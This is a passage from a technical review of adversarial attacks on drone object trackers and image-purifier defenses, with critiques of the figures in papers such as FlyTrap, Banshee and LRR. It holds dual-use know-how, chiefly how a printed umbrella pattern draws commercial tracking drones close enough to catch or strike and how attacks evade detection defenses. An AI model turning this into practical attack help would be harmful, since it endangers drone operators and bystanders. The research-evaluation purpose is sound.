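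The focusing module seems similarly fragile. Under attack, AVTrack scored 19.8 percent when the module was removed, but about 25 percent when the module kept either all or none of the noise in the less important areas. Results like these suggest that training is unstable, and the paper gives only one result for each setting. Several training runs per setting would show how much of the gap between 8.2 and 35.9 percent comes from the path loss. The route swap doesn't depend on these comparisons, because it uses a single trained generator.

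An attacker also needs to know which tracker the drone uses. A generator trained on one of the three trackers did less damage when applied to another, and the damage varied from pair to pair. The team attributes this to differences in how the trackers compute and use their gate scores. The strong results above therefore all come from white-box attacks.

### Attacks that raise computation

Some networks save work by dropping uninformative tokens, and an attacker can try to make them keep those tokens. In *SlowFormer*, Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues did this with a single square patch for all images. They trained the patch, which covers 8 percent of the image, to maximize the network's computation. The attack in *DeSparsify* (2024) instead computes a new perturbation for each image and changes each pixel value by up to 16.

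*Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares the two attacks on three image classifiers that save computation this way. The table shows billions of operations per image. The same network without any savings needs 4.6 billion.

| Classifier | No attack | SlowFormer | DeSparsify |
|---|---|---|---|
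| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 | 3.27 |

On A-ViT, both attacks wiped out the savings. DeSparsify barely changed the classifier's accuracy, while the basic SlowFormer patch ruined it. Navaneet and colleagues made a less conspicuous patch by adding a loss term for correct classification. On a smaller version of A-ViT, this patch undid 92 percent of the savings while lowering accuracy from 71.4 to 68.5 percent.

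*DeSparsify* reports that its attack increased operations on ATS by 74 percent. That is impossible for the network in the table, because going from 3.1 billion operations to the full 4.6 billion is an increase of only 48 percent. The figure is probably the share of the savings that the attack undid, which Goyal and colleagues put at 73 percent. They also report that energy use rose by about 72 percent while throughput changed by only about 8 percent, so extra operations don't cause a proportional delay.

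*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that these attacks can't push a network beyond its own maximum energy use. For drone trackers, that limit is low. SGLATrack and LGTrack run the same number of layers on every frame, so changing their choice of layer adds no work. AVTrack needs at most 2.4 billion operations. Wu and colleagues report that it usually runs more than half of its layers, and a version with exactly half needs 1.5 billion. An attack that turned on every layer would therefore usually raise the operation count by less than 60 percent.

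The added delay would be smaller still. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of layers in that shorter version, each extra layer added about 0.25 milliseconds on a Titan X. At that rate, running all twelve layers would take about 4.8 milliseconds per frame, compared with AVTrack's normal 3.9. The delay could differ on a Jetson board.

Liang and colleagues also adapted SlowFormer, an attack designed to increase computation, to AVTrack. It lowered precision on UAV123 from 84.8 to 82.7 percent, the same drop that random noise caused. They take this as evidence that path inversion is much stronger, but they don't report whether SlowFormer increased AVTrack's computation.

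### Changing or removing the gates

Liang and colleagues suggest three defenses in their conclusion: random gates, softer thresholds, and adversarial training (training the tracker on attacked frames). They did not test any of these defenses, although they promise in the main text that the supplementary material will include defense strategies. No known study has tested them on another layer-skipping drone tracker either.

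Random gates would make the route harder for an attacker to control, but they would also send clean frames along wrong routes. A wrong route can badly degrade tracking, as in the route swap, where the success score on clean video was 37.0 percent. The tracker would have to be trained to handle many different routes.

A softer threshold could replace the switch with a blend of the layer's output and its input:

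$$\Phi(x)=p(x)\,B(x)+\big(1-p(x)\big)\,x.$$

Blending removes the jump, but the tracker has to run every layer to compute $B(x)$, so it no longer saves any work. Blending only when the score is close to the threshold would still save most of that work. However, an attack that pushes the score far past this range would still turn the layer on or off.

The nearest evidence on adversarial training comes from A-ViT. After Navaneet and colleagues trained it on images with adversarial patches from a growing collection, a new SlowFormer patch undid 34 percent of its computation savings instead of 100 percent. Goyal and colleagues describe another defense, which caps the number of tokens in each layer. It reduced the share of savings that DeSparsify undid from 73.5 to 5.3 percent on ATS, but only from 100 to 36.9 percent on A-ViT. A similar cap on the number of layers would limit AVTrack's computation,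 but it wouldn't stop an attacker from turning off layers that the tracker needs.

The simplest option is a tracker without gates. Wu and colleagues built AVTrack-MD with half as many layers as AVTrack and trained it to reproduce the features of three AVTrack versions. It apparently runs all six layers on every frame, since the paper lists a single operation count for it instead of a range. Its precision averaged 83.6 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 84.1 percent for AVTrack, and it ran at 46.1 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, faster than AVTrack's 42.3.

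A tracker that always runs the same layers has no gates for an attacker to flip. AVTrack scored 50.4 percent when attacked frames went through the layers it had chosen for the clean frames. That score doesn't predict how well AVTrack-MD would do under attack, because an attacker would train a new generator against AVTrack-MD's features and score map. Liang and colleagues didn't test AVTrack-MD.

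## From edited frames to a flying drone

The path-inversion attack by Liang and colleagues changes the search region after the software has cropped it, as do Ad2Attack and most of the other attacks in the benchmark comparisons. To do this on a real drone, an attacker would need access to the tracking software running on it.

An attacker who can rewrite the search region can probably also rewrite the predicted box or send commands to the flight controller. Either would mislead the drone more directly than an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation's main advantage would be deniability, since someone reading the flight log afterward might mistake the failure for an ordinary tracking error.

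### Access to frames, sensors and scenes

An attacker who can edit the camera's frame, but not the cropped search region, has less control over small targets. For a 16-pixel target, the enlarged image of 255 by 255 pixels has about 16 times as many pixels as the 64 by 64 camera crop behind it. Enlarging by interpolation is a linear operation $R$, so a change $\eta$ to the crop reaches the network as

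$$\delta = R\eta.$$

In each color channel, $\eta$ has 4,096 free values, so the patterns that can reach the network span a subspace of at most 4,096 of 65,025 dimensions. A pattern computed for the enlarged image almost always lies outside this subspace, and the attacker can only approximate it. If the pattern consisted of independent random values, the best approximation would keep about 6 percent of its energy (the sum of its squared values). Smoother patterns would keep more.

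Attacks on the frame can still work, because the attacker can differentiate through the resizing step and compute the best $\eta$ directly. For a 100-pixel target, the crop has about 2.5 times as many pixels as the network's input, so resizing hardly limits the attack.

Access to the video link helps an attacker fool the tracker only if the tracker runs on the ground. If it runs on the drone, the link carries a copy of the video for the operator, and changing that copy misleads the operator but doesn't affect the tracker. Video compression also discards fine detail, probably including part of any faint pattern an attacker adds.

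Other attackers don't touch the data. With access to a sensor, they can use light or sound to disturb what the camera records or where it points. With access to the scene, they can put an object in front of the camera. Earlier attacks through the scene used television screens, printed sheets and projectors. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2026) considers these impractical against drones. A printed sheet is barely visible from the air, and a projector needs dim light and a flat surface nearby.

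### From the box to the flight controller

A benchmark ends with the predicted box, but on a drone the box goes to a control program that steers the flight. Xie and colleagues built a drone with a Jetson Orin Nano to study this step. An earlier version of the paper, *FlyTrap* (2025), describes the drone's control program, which keeps the box in the center of the picture, moves the drone forward or backward to keep the box at its original size, and ignores any box whose confidence is below a threshold.

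Under the size rule, an error that precision doesn't register can become dangerous. An object of length $s$ at distance $d$ appears with a length of $fs/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the drone follows a person of height $S$ from a distance $d_0$, and the tracker then locks onto something of height $s$. The drone moves until the new box is as large as the old one was, which happens at

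$$d = d_0\,\frac{s}{S}.$$

If the person is 1.7 meters tall and 12 meters away, and the box shrinks to an area 0.5 meters high, the drone stops about 3.5 meters from them. Halving the box's height around the same center would halve the drone's distance without changing precision.

The confidence rule can limit the harm from an attack that only flattens the score map. Such an attack may push the confidence below the threshold, and the drone would then stop following instead of flying somewhere else. The operator can select the target again. A false peak with a high score is worse because the drone follows it. Benchmarks count both cases as lost targets.

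A drone's camera turns toward the box the tracker predicts, so a wrong box can make the real target leave the picture. In a recorded video, the tracker's errors don't affect the camera's movement. Liang and colleagues warn that attacks on trackers could cause collisions in high-speed flight, but benchmark scores can't show whether a drone would collide with anything.

### An umbrella that draws the drone closer

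FlyTrap exploits the size rule. The person being followed opens a printed umbrella and points it at the drone. If the attack works, the tracker locks onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone approaches because the target seems to be moving away. The person could be a criminal avoiding the police or someone trying to stop a stalker. Xie and colleagues aimed for three distances: 9 meters, where a net gun can catch the drone; 6 meters, where a known attack on stereo cameras works; and 0.5 meters, where the person can hit it.

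The FlyTrap experiments covered SiamRPN with three different backbones and MixFormer, a larger transformer tracker, but none of the trackers designed for drones, such as SiamAPN or AVTrack. The first tests used recorded aerial video, with the pattern added to the umbrella digitally. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had high enough confidence. The table shows the percentage of successful frames, averaged over several thresholds, for FlyTrap and for an umbrella that carries a photo of the person.

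| Tracker | Photo | FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3 | 78.7 |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 37.2 | 35.6 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | 24.9 | 50.8 |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | 35.5 | 49.1 |

The paper describes FlyTrap as consistently better than the photo, but the photo was slightly ahead with AlexNet. FlyTrap's advantage was clearer with a new person in a new place, where it averaged 34.0 percent and the photo averaged 12.6 percent.

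These are white-box results. When the team applied a pattern to a tracker other than the one it was computed for, the average fell to 4.0 percent. A simpler version of FlyTrap, which doesn't account for the drone's approach, transferred somewhat better, at 13.1 percent.

The paper also overstates what a given success rate means for distance. It defines shrinkage as a ratio of areas but treats it as a ratio of lengths when calculating distance, so it concludes that a box with half the umbrella's area would halve the distance. Half the area means 71 percent of the length, so if the person and the umbrella were the same size, the drone would stop at 71 percent of its original distance. This error doesn't affect the physical tests, which measured distance directly.

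The attack worked well at up to 20 meters when a phone filmed the printed umbrellas, and some umbrellas still worked at 30 or 40 meters. In simulated views, it tolerated aiming errors of about 10 degrees but became much weaker at 30 degrees.

### A carried drone and three flying ones

Xie and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate in white-box closed-loop tests, but the drone did not fly in them. An experimenter carried it toward the umbrella until the tracker's box was as large as it had been at the start. This tests the tracker and the geometry of the size rule, but not the effects of the flight controller's delays, braking and tilting. The tests also used the same person and place as the training videos.

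The drone started from seven distances, from 6 to 12 meters. If these were 1 meter apart, four of them already met the 9-meter goal before the attack began. The results for 0.5 meters are more informative. The two umbrellas designed for the whole approach drew the drone that close every time, and the other four never did.

The team then flew three commercial drones without knowing which trackers they used. Each made ten flights.

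| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

These flights are the strongest evidence that an attack on a tracker can change what a commercial drone does. The tracking box on the Mini's remote control shrank onto part of the umbrella. Moments later, the drone was flying forward at 5 meters per second and descending at 2.5, fast enough to cover 12 meters in about two seconds. In separate demonstrations, the team caught the Mini with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella.

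Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. The team had computed its pattern for MixFormer, using the simpler version of the attack. As a control, they opened a plain black umbrella ten times, and none of the drones reacted. Another printed umbrella with similar colors and brightness also failed. Both results suggest that the pattern mattered, not just that an umbrella hid the person. The flights didn't include an umbrella with an ordinary photo, so they can't show whether the attack needed a computed pattern.

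Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since 6 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 percent. The distances were also approximate, because an observer estimated them by walking beside the drone past markers on the ground.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini has. The starting distances could also explain the difference. To get within 0.5 meters of a person, a drone that starts 2 meters away has to mistake something a quarter of the person's height for the whole person. For a drone that starts 12 meters away, the fraction is one twenty-fourth.

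### Checks for implausible tracking

The team also tested whether three existing defenses would detect the attack. PercepGuard checks whether the shape and movement of the tracker's box fit the type of object. VOGUES compares that box with an object detector's and checks the person's pose. VisionGuard looks for implausible changes in the vehicle's own motion. Researchers developed these defenses for other vision systems, mostly those of self-driving cars.

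Xie and colleagues also built defense-aware attacks for PercepGuard and VOGUES, each optimized to avoid one defense's alarm. The table shows how often each defense raised an alarm, as a percentage averaged over the four trackers.

| Defense | Normal tracking | Original FlyTrap | Defense-aware FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7 | 60.7 | 2.8 |
| VOGUES | 3.7 | 88.8 | 52.4 |

PercepGuard became almost useless. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it also raised one for an ordinary umbrella in 66.3 percent of cases, so a drone that reacted to every alarm would often stop following people with umbrellas. Avoiding the alarms lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10 percentage points on any tracker.

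VisionGuard also failed to detect the attack, but the team tested this only in a simulator, with the drone and the person moving along a straight line. The commercial flights didn't use the defense-aware versions, so there is no evidence yet that one umbrella can both fool an unknown tracker and evade a defense.

### Sound that moves the camera

In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) attacked the gimbal, the motorized mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. The gimbal relies on a gyroscope, which measures rotation using a tiny vibrating mass. Certain sounds shake this mass and make the gyroscope register a rotation that isn't happening. The gimbal then turns the camera to compensate, which shifts the picture.

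This is a sensor attack because every frame that reaches the tracker is a real picture of the scene. It breaks the tracker's assumption that the target will be close to where it was in the last frame. The attacker adds no pattern to the pixels, so there is no perturbation budget and nothing for an image-cleaning network to remove.

One of the two simulated gimbals could turn at up to 135 degrees per second. At 30 frames per second, that would shift the picture from the earlier example camera (1,280 pixels wide, with an 80-degree field of view) by about 60 pixels between frames. A 16-pixel target would leave its search region within one frame. A 50-pixel target would stay inside, but a Hanning window would cut its score to about a third. Another person who had been standing 60 pixels from the target, on the side the camera turned toward, would now be at the center of the search region and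 keep their full score.

In simulation, the attack made five trackers switch to the other person or vehicle in 75.0 percent of trials. The trackers either switched or lost their target in 93.6 percent. DaSiamRPN, a Siamese tracker designed to ignore similar objects, switched in 93 to 97 percent of trials. SORT, which relies on motion rather than appearance, switched in 56 to 59 percent. The team says the rates differ because a tracker that recognizes people well moves to the other person, while a weaker one drifts into the background.

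The paper calls switching negligible when there is no attack, but SORT switched in 11 percent of calm trials, and KCF, the correlation filter, switched in 18 percent of trials with gusty wind. SORT also lost its target in 75 percent of the windy trials, so its 94 to 96 percent failure rate under attack doesn't show much about the attack.

In the simulations, switching became less common at 60 frames per second, where the same turn shifts the picture half as far between frames. It also became less common when the drone followed pedestrians from 20 meters up instead of 10, but the tracker lost its target more often at that height. The attack's success against SiamRPN fell sharply as the two people moved apart.

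### Sixty percent in the air

The paper's headline success rate of 95.5 percent comes from 110 physical trials, 100 on a test bench and 10 in flight. A trial counts as a success if the tracker switched targets or lost its target. In flight, the drone's built-in tracker switched to the wrong person in 6 of the 10 trials and lost the target in another 2.

The team fixed the sound device to the gimbal before takeoff, so a real attacker would first need physical access to the drone. The attacker would also need an identical gimbal to study in advance, someone to walk near the target, and ground sensors to track the drone and both people. A contact-free version worked on the bench with a loudspeaker about 10 centimeters from the gimbal. Li, Brewington and colleagues mention other researchers' acoustic attacks from up to 7.6 meters away, but they didn't test Banshee at that range or through the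 air in flight.

During the flight trials, the drone hovered at about 5 meters, and the success rate was based on which person was in the tracking box. The trials therefore don't show how the drone would behave if it flew after the wrong person. The paper's reviewers also raised concerns about the small number of targets and the controlled conditions.

An operator might also notice the attack. In successful simulated trials, the camera turned by up to 30 degrees on average. With an 80-degree field of view, a 30-degree turn shifts the picture by more than a third of its width, though Li, Brewington and colleagues consider the attack stealthy.

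Most of the paper's defenses are untested proposals. The most practical one compares the motion visible in the video with the gyroscope's readings, which should agree unless something is disturbing the sensor. It would need only software, though an attacker might try to manipulate both measurements. The team did test camera motion compensation, which gave limited protection. UCMCTrack, which uses it, still switched in 61 to 69 percent of simulated trials. Limiting how fast the gimbal can turn also reduced the attack's success, but it would make normal tracking of fast targets harder.

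### What the onboard demonstrations add

Fu and colleagues ran Ad2Attack on a Jetson, and Jia, Li and colleagues used it on a drone. Both teams altered the images in software and reported the resulting drop in IoU. Liang and colleagues show a similar drop for path inversion on a drone tracking platform. These demonstrations do not establish how an attacker would get into the software or how the flight controller would respond to an incorrect bounding box.

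FlyTrap's test flights with commercial drones answer the question about the controller, but only for a conspicuous printed object, not a faint perturbation. Banshee's flights show that a commercial tracker can switch targets when the camera moves unexpectedly. Neither result confirms the benchmark scores of pixel attacks, because neither attack changed the frames in software.

The flight tests also involved fairly large targets. In the example camera, a person 1.7 meters tall and 0.5 meters wide, seen from the side at 12 meters, covers about 108 by 32 pixels. The square root of that area, the size measure used for WebUAV-3M, is 59 pixels, slightly above that dataset's average of 50. At 2 meters, the starting distance of the two lighter drones, it is about 350 pixels. The drones' cameras have higher resolution than the example camera, so their trackers may have had even more detail.

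A drone that follows people from high up may be safer from printed objects but more vulnerable to disturbances of its gimbal, because people look smaller from there. An umbrella 1 meter wide spans 64 pixels at 12 meters but fewer than 8 at 100 meters, too few to show a detailed pattern unless the camera zooms in. But a sudden turn of the camera moves a small target out of the tracker's search region more easily than a large one. This fits Banshee's simulations, in which the tracker lost the target altogether more often at greater height.

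## Networks that clean the image before tracking

A purifier is a network that rebuilds each image before the tracker processes it. Ideally, it removes the adversarial changes and leaves the rest of the picture as it was. Most purifiers for tracking work on the search region, which takes less computation than rebuilding the whole frame.

The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes the tracker itself and tends to protect only against attacks like those in the training data. In *LRR*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained SiamRPN++ further on images attacked with CSA. On UAV123, this raised its precision under CSA from 46.5 to 74.2 percent but lowered it under SPARK, another attack, from 40.8 to 34.5 percent. Their purifier, also called LRR, brought precision to about 80 percent under both attacks without changing the tracker.

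A purifier helps only if the attacker changes the image before the purifier processes it. An attacker who can edit the search region inside the tracking software might be able to do so after purification. A purifier also isn't meant to remove real objects such as FlyTrap's umbrella, because a faithful reconstruction of the scene includes them.

### Training with a frozen tracker

Jia, Li and colleagues trained their purifier on search regions from GOT-10k, with SiamRPN++ as the tracker. Each training step works like this:

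1. An attack alters a clean search region.
2. The purifier rebuilds the altered image.
3. SiamRPN++ processes both the rebuilt image and the clean original.
4. Three kinds of loss measure how much the two images differ in their pixels, in the tracker's features and in the tracker's outputs.
5. The training program adjusts the purifier to reduce these differences and keeps the tracker's weights fixed.

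The purifier is trained to restore the tracker's response to the clean image, not to match the true bounding box. If SiamRPN++ makes an error on a clean frame, the purifier learns to reproduce that error.

The team trained the purifier only on attacked images, assuming it would leave clean ones unchanged. They used Ad2Attack, CSA and TAP for training and kept SPARK for the tests.

The purifier is a U-Net, the same kind of network that Jia, Li and Yuan used in 2024 for their stronger attack. It enlarges the search region to 512 by 512 pixels, halves the width and height eight times, down to 2 by 2, and then rebuilds the image. The fixed input size lets one purifier work with trackers that have different search regions, such as SiamRPN++ and SiamAPN.

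With $o$ for the clean original, $r$ for the rebuilt image and $N$ for the number of images in a training batch, the pixel and feature losses are

$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{700}{N}\lVert I^{r}-I^{o}\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{feature}}=\frac{500}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert F_i^{r}-F_i^{o}\rVert,$$

where $F_i$ are the features in selected layers of the tracker's backbone. The feature loss is there because a change that is small in pixels can grow as it passes through the network.

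The decision loss has two parts, which mirror the losses in Ad2Attack. One compares target and background probabilities, and the other compares boxes:

$$L_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{T}\lvert P_t^{r}-P_t^{o}\rvert+\sum_{B}\lvert P_b^{r}-P_b^{o}\rvert\Big),$$

$$L_{\text{drift}}=\frac{10}{N}\sum_{T}\Big(\lvert R_w^{r}R_h^{r}-R_w^{o}R_h^{o}\rvert+(R_x^{r}-R_x^{o})^2+(R_y^{r}-R_y^{o})^2\Big).$$

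As before, $T$ and $B$ are the positions that the tracker classifies as target and background on the clean image. The definition of $B$ contains the same mistake as in Ad2Attack. If the code used this definition, the score loss would not penalize false peaks in the background.

The size term can also miss changes in the box's size. In SiamRPN++, $R_w$ and $R_h$ are logarithms, so their product isn't the box's area. If both are 0.5, the box is 1.65 times as wide and as tall as its anchor. If both are −0.5, it is only 0.61 times as wide and as tall. The product is 0.25 in both cases, so the term would measure no difference if an attack shrank the first box to the second. The pixel and feature losses can still penalize the perturbation that caused the shrinking.

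### What each loss contributes

Jia, Li and colleagues used 180 GOT-10k videos that they had held back for validation to compare several versions of the training. Scores are in percent.

| Losses in training | Precision | Success score |
|---|---|---|
| All, with the chosen weights | 61.7 | 49.7 |
| All, with every weight set to 1 | 51.8 | 32.4 |
| Feature loss only | 55.2 | 41.0 |
| Decision loss only | 53.2 | 35.8 |
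| Pixel loss only | 52.0 | 34.4 |

Training the purifier on the feature, pixel and decision losses together works much better than training it on any one of them, and the feature loss does best on its own. Unweighted, the feature and pixel losses are hundreds of times smaller than the decision loss and hardly affect training, which is probably why a purifier trained with equal weights does no better than one trained with a single loss. The chosen weights of 500 and 700 bring the feature and pixel losses up to the size of the decision loss. Moderate changes to these weights mattered much less. Two other sets of similar size gave precisions of 60.9 and 59.8 percent.

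The comparison doesn't test pairs of losses, so it doesn't show whether all three are necessary. It also gives no scores for clean or undefended validation videos, so readers can't calculate from the 61.7 percent what share of the damage was repaired.

### Recovery on aerial video

The table shows each tracker's precision and success score, in that order, on attacked frames cleaned by the purifier. Each is given as a percentage of the tracker's corresponding score on clean video without the purifier.

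| Tracker | Attack | UAVTrack112 | UAV123 | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Ad2Attack | 94.5 / 93.8 | 93.8 / 93.0 | 97.4 / 93.3 |
| SiamRPN++ | CSA | 96.6 / 94.8 | 100 / 99.3 | 100 / 96.7 |
| SiamRPN++ | SPARK | 95.8 / 95.1 | 94.6 / 93.6 | 98.1 / 97.0 |
| SiamRPN++ | TAP | 96.1 / 91.6 | 90.9 / 88.8 | 91.2 / 81.8 |
| SiamAPN | Ad2Attack | 94.2 / 90.9 | 93.6 / 91.8 | 100 / 95.4 |
| SiamAPN | CSA | 97.3 / 96.1 | 96.9 / 97.0 | 104 / 99.2 |
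| SiamAPN | SPARK | 96.3 / 94.5 | 93.9 / 92.9 | 102 / 100 |
| SiamAPN | TAP | 89.7 / 78.8 | 85.6 / 80.1 | 91.5 / 70.6 |

These gains are large, because SiamAPN without the purifier kept less than half of its precision under SPARK and Ad2Attack. The purifier also transferred well between trackers. Jia, Li and colleagues trained it only with SiamRPN++ and used it unchanged with SiamAPN. With the purifier, SiamMask, the third tracker they tested, kept on average 94.2 percent of its precision and 91.2 percent of its success score.

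TAP is the exception. SiamAPN regained 86 to 92 percent of its precision but only 71 to 80 percent of its success score, so its boxes were often near the target but fit it poorly. The poor fit would matter on a drone that estimates its distance from the target by the size of the box, as the drone in the FlyTrap experiments did.

The purifier handled SPARK, which wasn't in its training data, about as well as Ad2Attack. That is encouraging, but SPARK's perturbations are unusually easy to remove, as a test with simple resizing (described below) shows. The experiments used the other three attacks in both training and testing, and the paper mentions only one implementation of each. An attacker could train a new generator with the same losses and get a different pattern, and the experiments don't show whether the purifier would remove it.

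The benchmark results also don't quite match the test of the losses on the validation videos, where the decision loss alone fell well short of the combination. Jia, Li and colleagues retrained the 2024 purifier by Jia, Li and Yuan, which they describe as using only the decision loss, on the new training set. Under Ad2Attack, SiamRPN++ kept an average of 96.5 percent of its precision with the older design and 95.2 percent with the new one. The two designs were also nearly equal under CSA and SPARK, and the new one was clearly better only under TAP, by 8.9 percentage points. The extra losses may therefore matter less on aerial video than the validation scores suggest, except against attacks on features.

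### Accuracy lost on clean video

Most drone missions will probably not involve an attack, so the purifier's effect on clean frames also matters. The table shows percent precision on clean video without and with the purifier.

| Tracker | UAVTrack112 | UAV123 | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 81.5 → 78.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 | 82.1 → 80.5 |
| SiamAPN | 81.2 → 80.0 | 76.5 → 72.8 | 70.8 → 71.5 |
| SiamMask | 79.4 → 79.0 | 79.0 → 78.2 | 80.3 → 83.1 |

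Jia, Li and colleagues conclude that the purifier maintains tracking performance, which is roughly true on average, but SiamAPN lost 3.7 points on UAV123 with the purifier. Without any defense, SiamAPN lost only 4.8 points to CSA, the attack it resists best.

Whether the purifier pays off in such a case depends on how often attacks happen. Let $q$ be the share of video under attack. On UAV123, the purifier raises SiamAPN's precision under SPARK from 33.7 to 71.8 percent, a gain of 38.1 points. It improves the overall average if

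$$38.1\,q > 3.7\,(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above 9 percent. Under CSA, the gain is only 2.4 points, and $q$ would have to be above 61 percent. The calculation treats every lost frame as equally bad. An operator who fears a deliberate loss of the target more than slightly worse tracking would accept a lower threshold.

In five of the nine combinations of tracker and benchmark, precision after cleaning was higher on frames attacked with CSA than on unattacked frames. On UAV123, SiamAPN reached 74.1 percent on cleaned CSA frames and 72.8 percent on cleaned unattacked frames. This is probably because the purifier was trained without clean images, so it may process unattacked frames as if they contained an attack pattern. Adding clean images to the training set is an obvious remedy, but the paper doesn't test it.

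Other defenses vary widely in how much they lower precision on clean video. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that LRR lowered SiamRPN++'s precision by only 0.2 points on UAV123 but by 3.6 points on OTB100, a general benchmark. A defense that isn't a purifier network, published by Jia, Ma and colleagues along with RTAA, lowered it by 14.3 points on UAV123.

### LRR: neighboring frames and a word for the target

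LRR computes each pixel's color from the pixels around it, both in the current frame and in earlier ones. The idea is that neighboring pixels usually look alike, so they contain enough information to replace an altered one. For a point $p$ with a position and a time, the color is

$$\hat V(p)=\sum_{q}\omega_q\, f\big(z_q,\operatorname{dist}(p,q)\big).$$

Here $q$ runs over the neighboring pixels, $z_q$ holds each pixel's features, $f$ is a small network that turns features and distance into a color, and $\omega_q$ gives closer pixels more weight. To save computation, LRR first combines neighbors within each frame and then combines the results across frames. With nine neighbors in each of five frames, this takes 14 terms per pixel instead of 45.

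The formula also works for points between pixels. A second network uses this to shift each sampling point slightly, based on the pixel's features and a text description of the target. LRR gets the description by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to pick the object category closest to the template from a list. For a template that shows a car, the description might be "car".

Chen, Ren and colleagues trained LRR on about 490,000 five-frame sequences. They used only one attack in training, FGSM computed on SiamRPN++, and trained the network only to match the clean pixels. They also tried adding a loss that compared the rebuilt image's features with the template's, but saw no clear benefit.

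The next table separates the effects of LRR's parts by showing SiamRPN++'s precision (%) on UAV123. DISCO is a single-image purifier that the team adapted from image classification.

| Defense | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 41.2 | 70.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| DISCO | 79.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| LRR without shifted points | 79.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 77.9 |
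| LRR without text | 79.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| LRR | 79.3 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 79.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from rebuilding single images. DISCO, which uses neither earlier frames nor text, is within about 4 points of LRR under every attack, and the text adds at most 2 points. The number of frames mattered somewhat more on OTB100, where using five instead of one raised precision under attack by 1.0 to 5.3 points.

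Earlier frames may help LRR less when the drone is moving. LRR combines features from the same position in each search region, so it works best when the target stays in the same place within the region. If a target is 16 pixels wide, a 4-pixel error in the last box shifts it within the region by a quarter of its width. LRR's good results on UAV123 show that this isn't a serious problem on average, but the paper doesn't break them down by target size.

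One of its main results is also doubtful. The introduction reports that LRR scores 0.283 under SPARK on VOT2019, another general benchmark, and that this beats the tracker's score on clean video. The results table gives 0.269 under SPARK, which is below the 0.277 for clean video without LRR.

### Why LRR stops SPARK but not TAP

Jia, Li and colleagues also ran LRR on their three aerial benchmarks. The table shows what percentage of its clean precision SiamRPN++ kept. The last two rows are for the retrained 2024 purifier and the 2025 purifier.

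| Attack | Defense | UAVTrack112 | UAV123 | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | None | 49.7 | 73.2 | 37.4 |
| SPARK | LRR | 99.3 | 101 | 101 |
| TAP | None | 66.6 | 60.6 | 61.3 |
| TAP | LRR | 69.7 | 70.1 | 62.4 |
| TAP | Jia, Li and Yuan | 79.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| TAP | Jia, Li and colleagues | 96.1 | 90.9 | 91.2 |

LRR restores SiamRPN++ to full performance under SPARK. Under TAP, the tracker keeps 62 to 70 percent of its precision with LRR and 61 to 67 percent without a defense, and LRR barely helps on two of the three benchmarks.

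Jia, Li and colleagues attribute this to LRR overlooking attacks on features. Their explanation has some merit, since LRR's training compares only pixels. A rebuilt image can be very close to the original in pixels and still contain enough of the perturbation to disturb the tracker's features.

The training data are another likely cause. FGSM and SPARK both compute their perturbations from the tracker's own derivatives, so LRR's training examples resembled SPARK's perturbations. TAP's perturbations come from a generator trained for a different objective, and LRR was not trained on any of them. The 2024 purifier's results support this explanation. Like LRR, it has no feature loss, but it restored 80 to 86 percent of precision after training on TAP examples. The 2025 purifier, which adds the feature loss, restored another 5 to 16 points.

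SPARK is also easy to disrupt. Without using a purifier, Chen, Ren and colleagues shrank the OTB100 images to 70 percent of their width and height, then enlarged them again. The table shows SiamRPN++'s precision in percent, with a test of JPEG compression for comparison.

| Processing | No attack | RTAA | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| Resizing to 70 percent | 85.9 | 62.0 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
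| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.1 | 66.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 |
| LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Resizing removes practically all of SPARK's effect, which is consistent with the very small pixel changes that Guo and colleagues measured. Almost any processing can disrupt such a faint pattern, so SPARK is a weak test of a purifier, and RTAA is a harder one.

No known experiment has applied the same resizing to TAP or retrained LRR on TAP examples. Either test would help show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from LRR's training.

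LRR also did worse on SiamAPN, the lightweight tracker, than on SiamRPN++. Under TAP, SiamAPN kept 37 to 51 percent of its precision with LRR, compared with 33 to 44 percent without it. Under Ad2Attack, it regained 66 to 80 percent of its precision but only 46 to 58 percent of its success score. On UAVDT, LRR lowered SiamAPN's precision under CSA from 68.0 to 62.9 percent. LRR's results on SiamRPN++ therefore may not hold for a smaller tracker on a drone.

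### Training on true boxes instead of clean images

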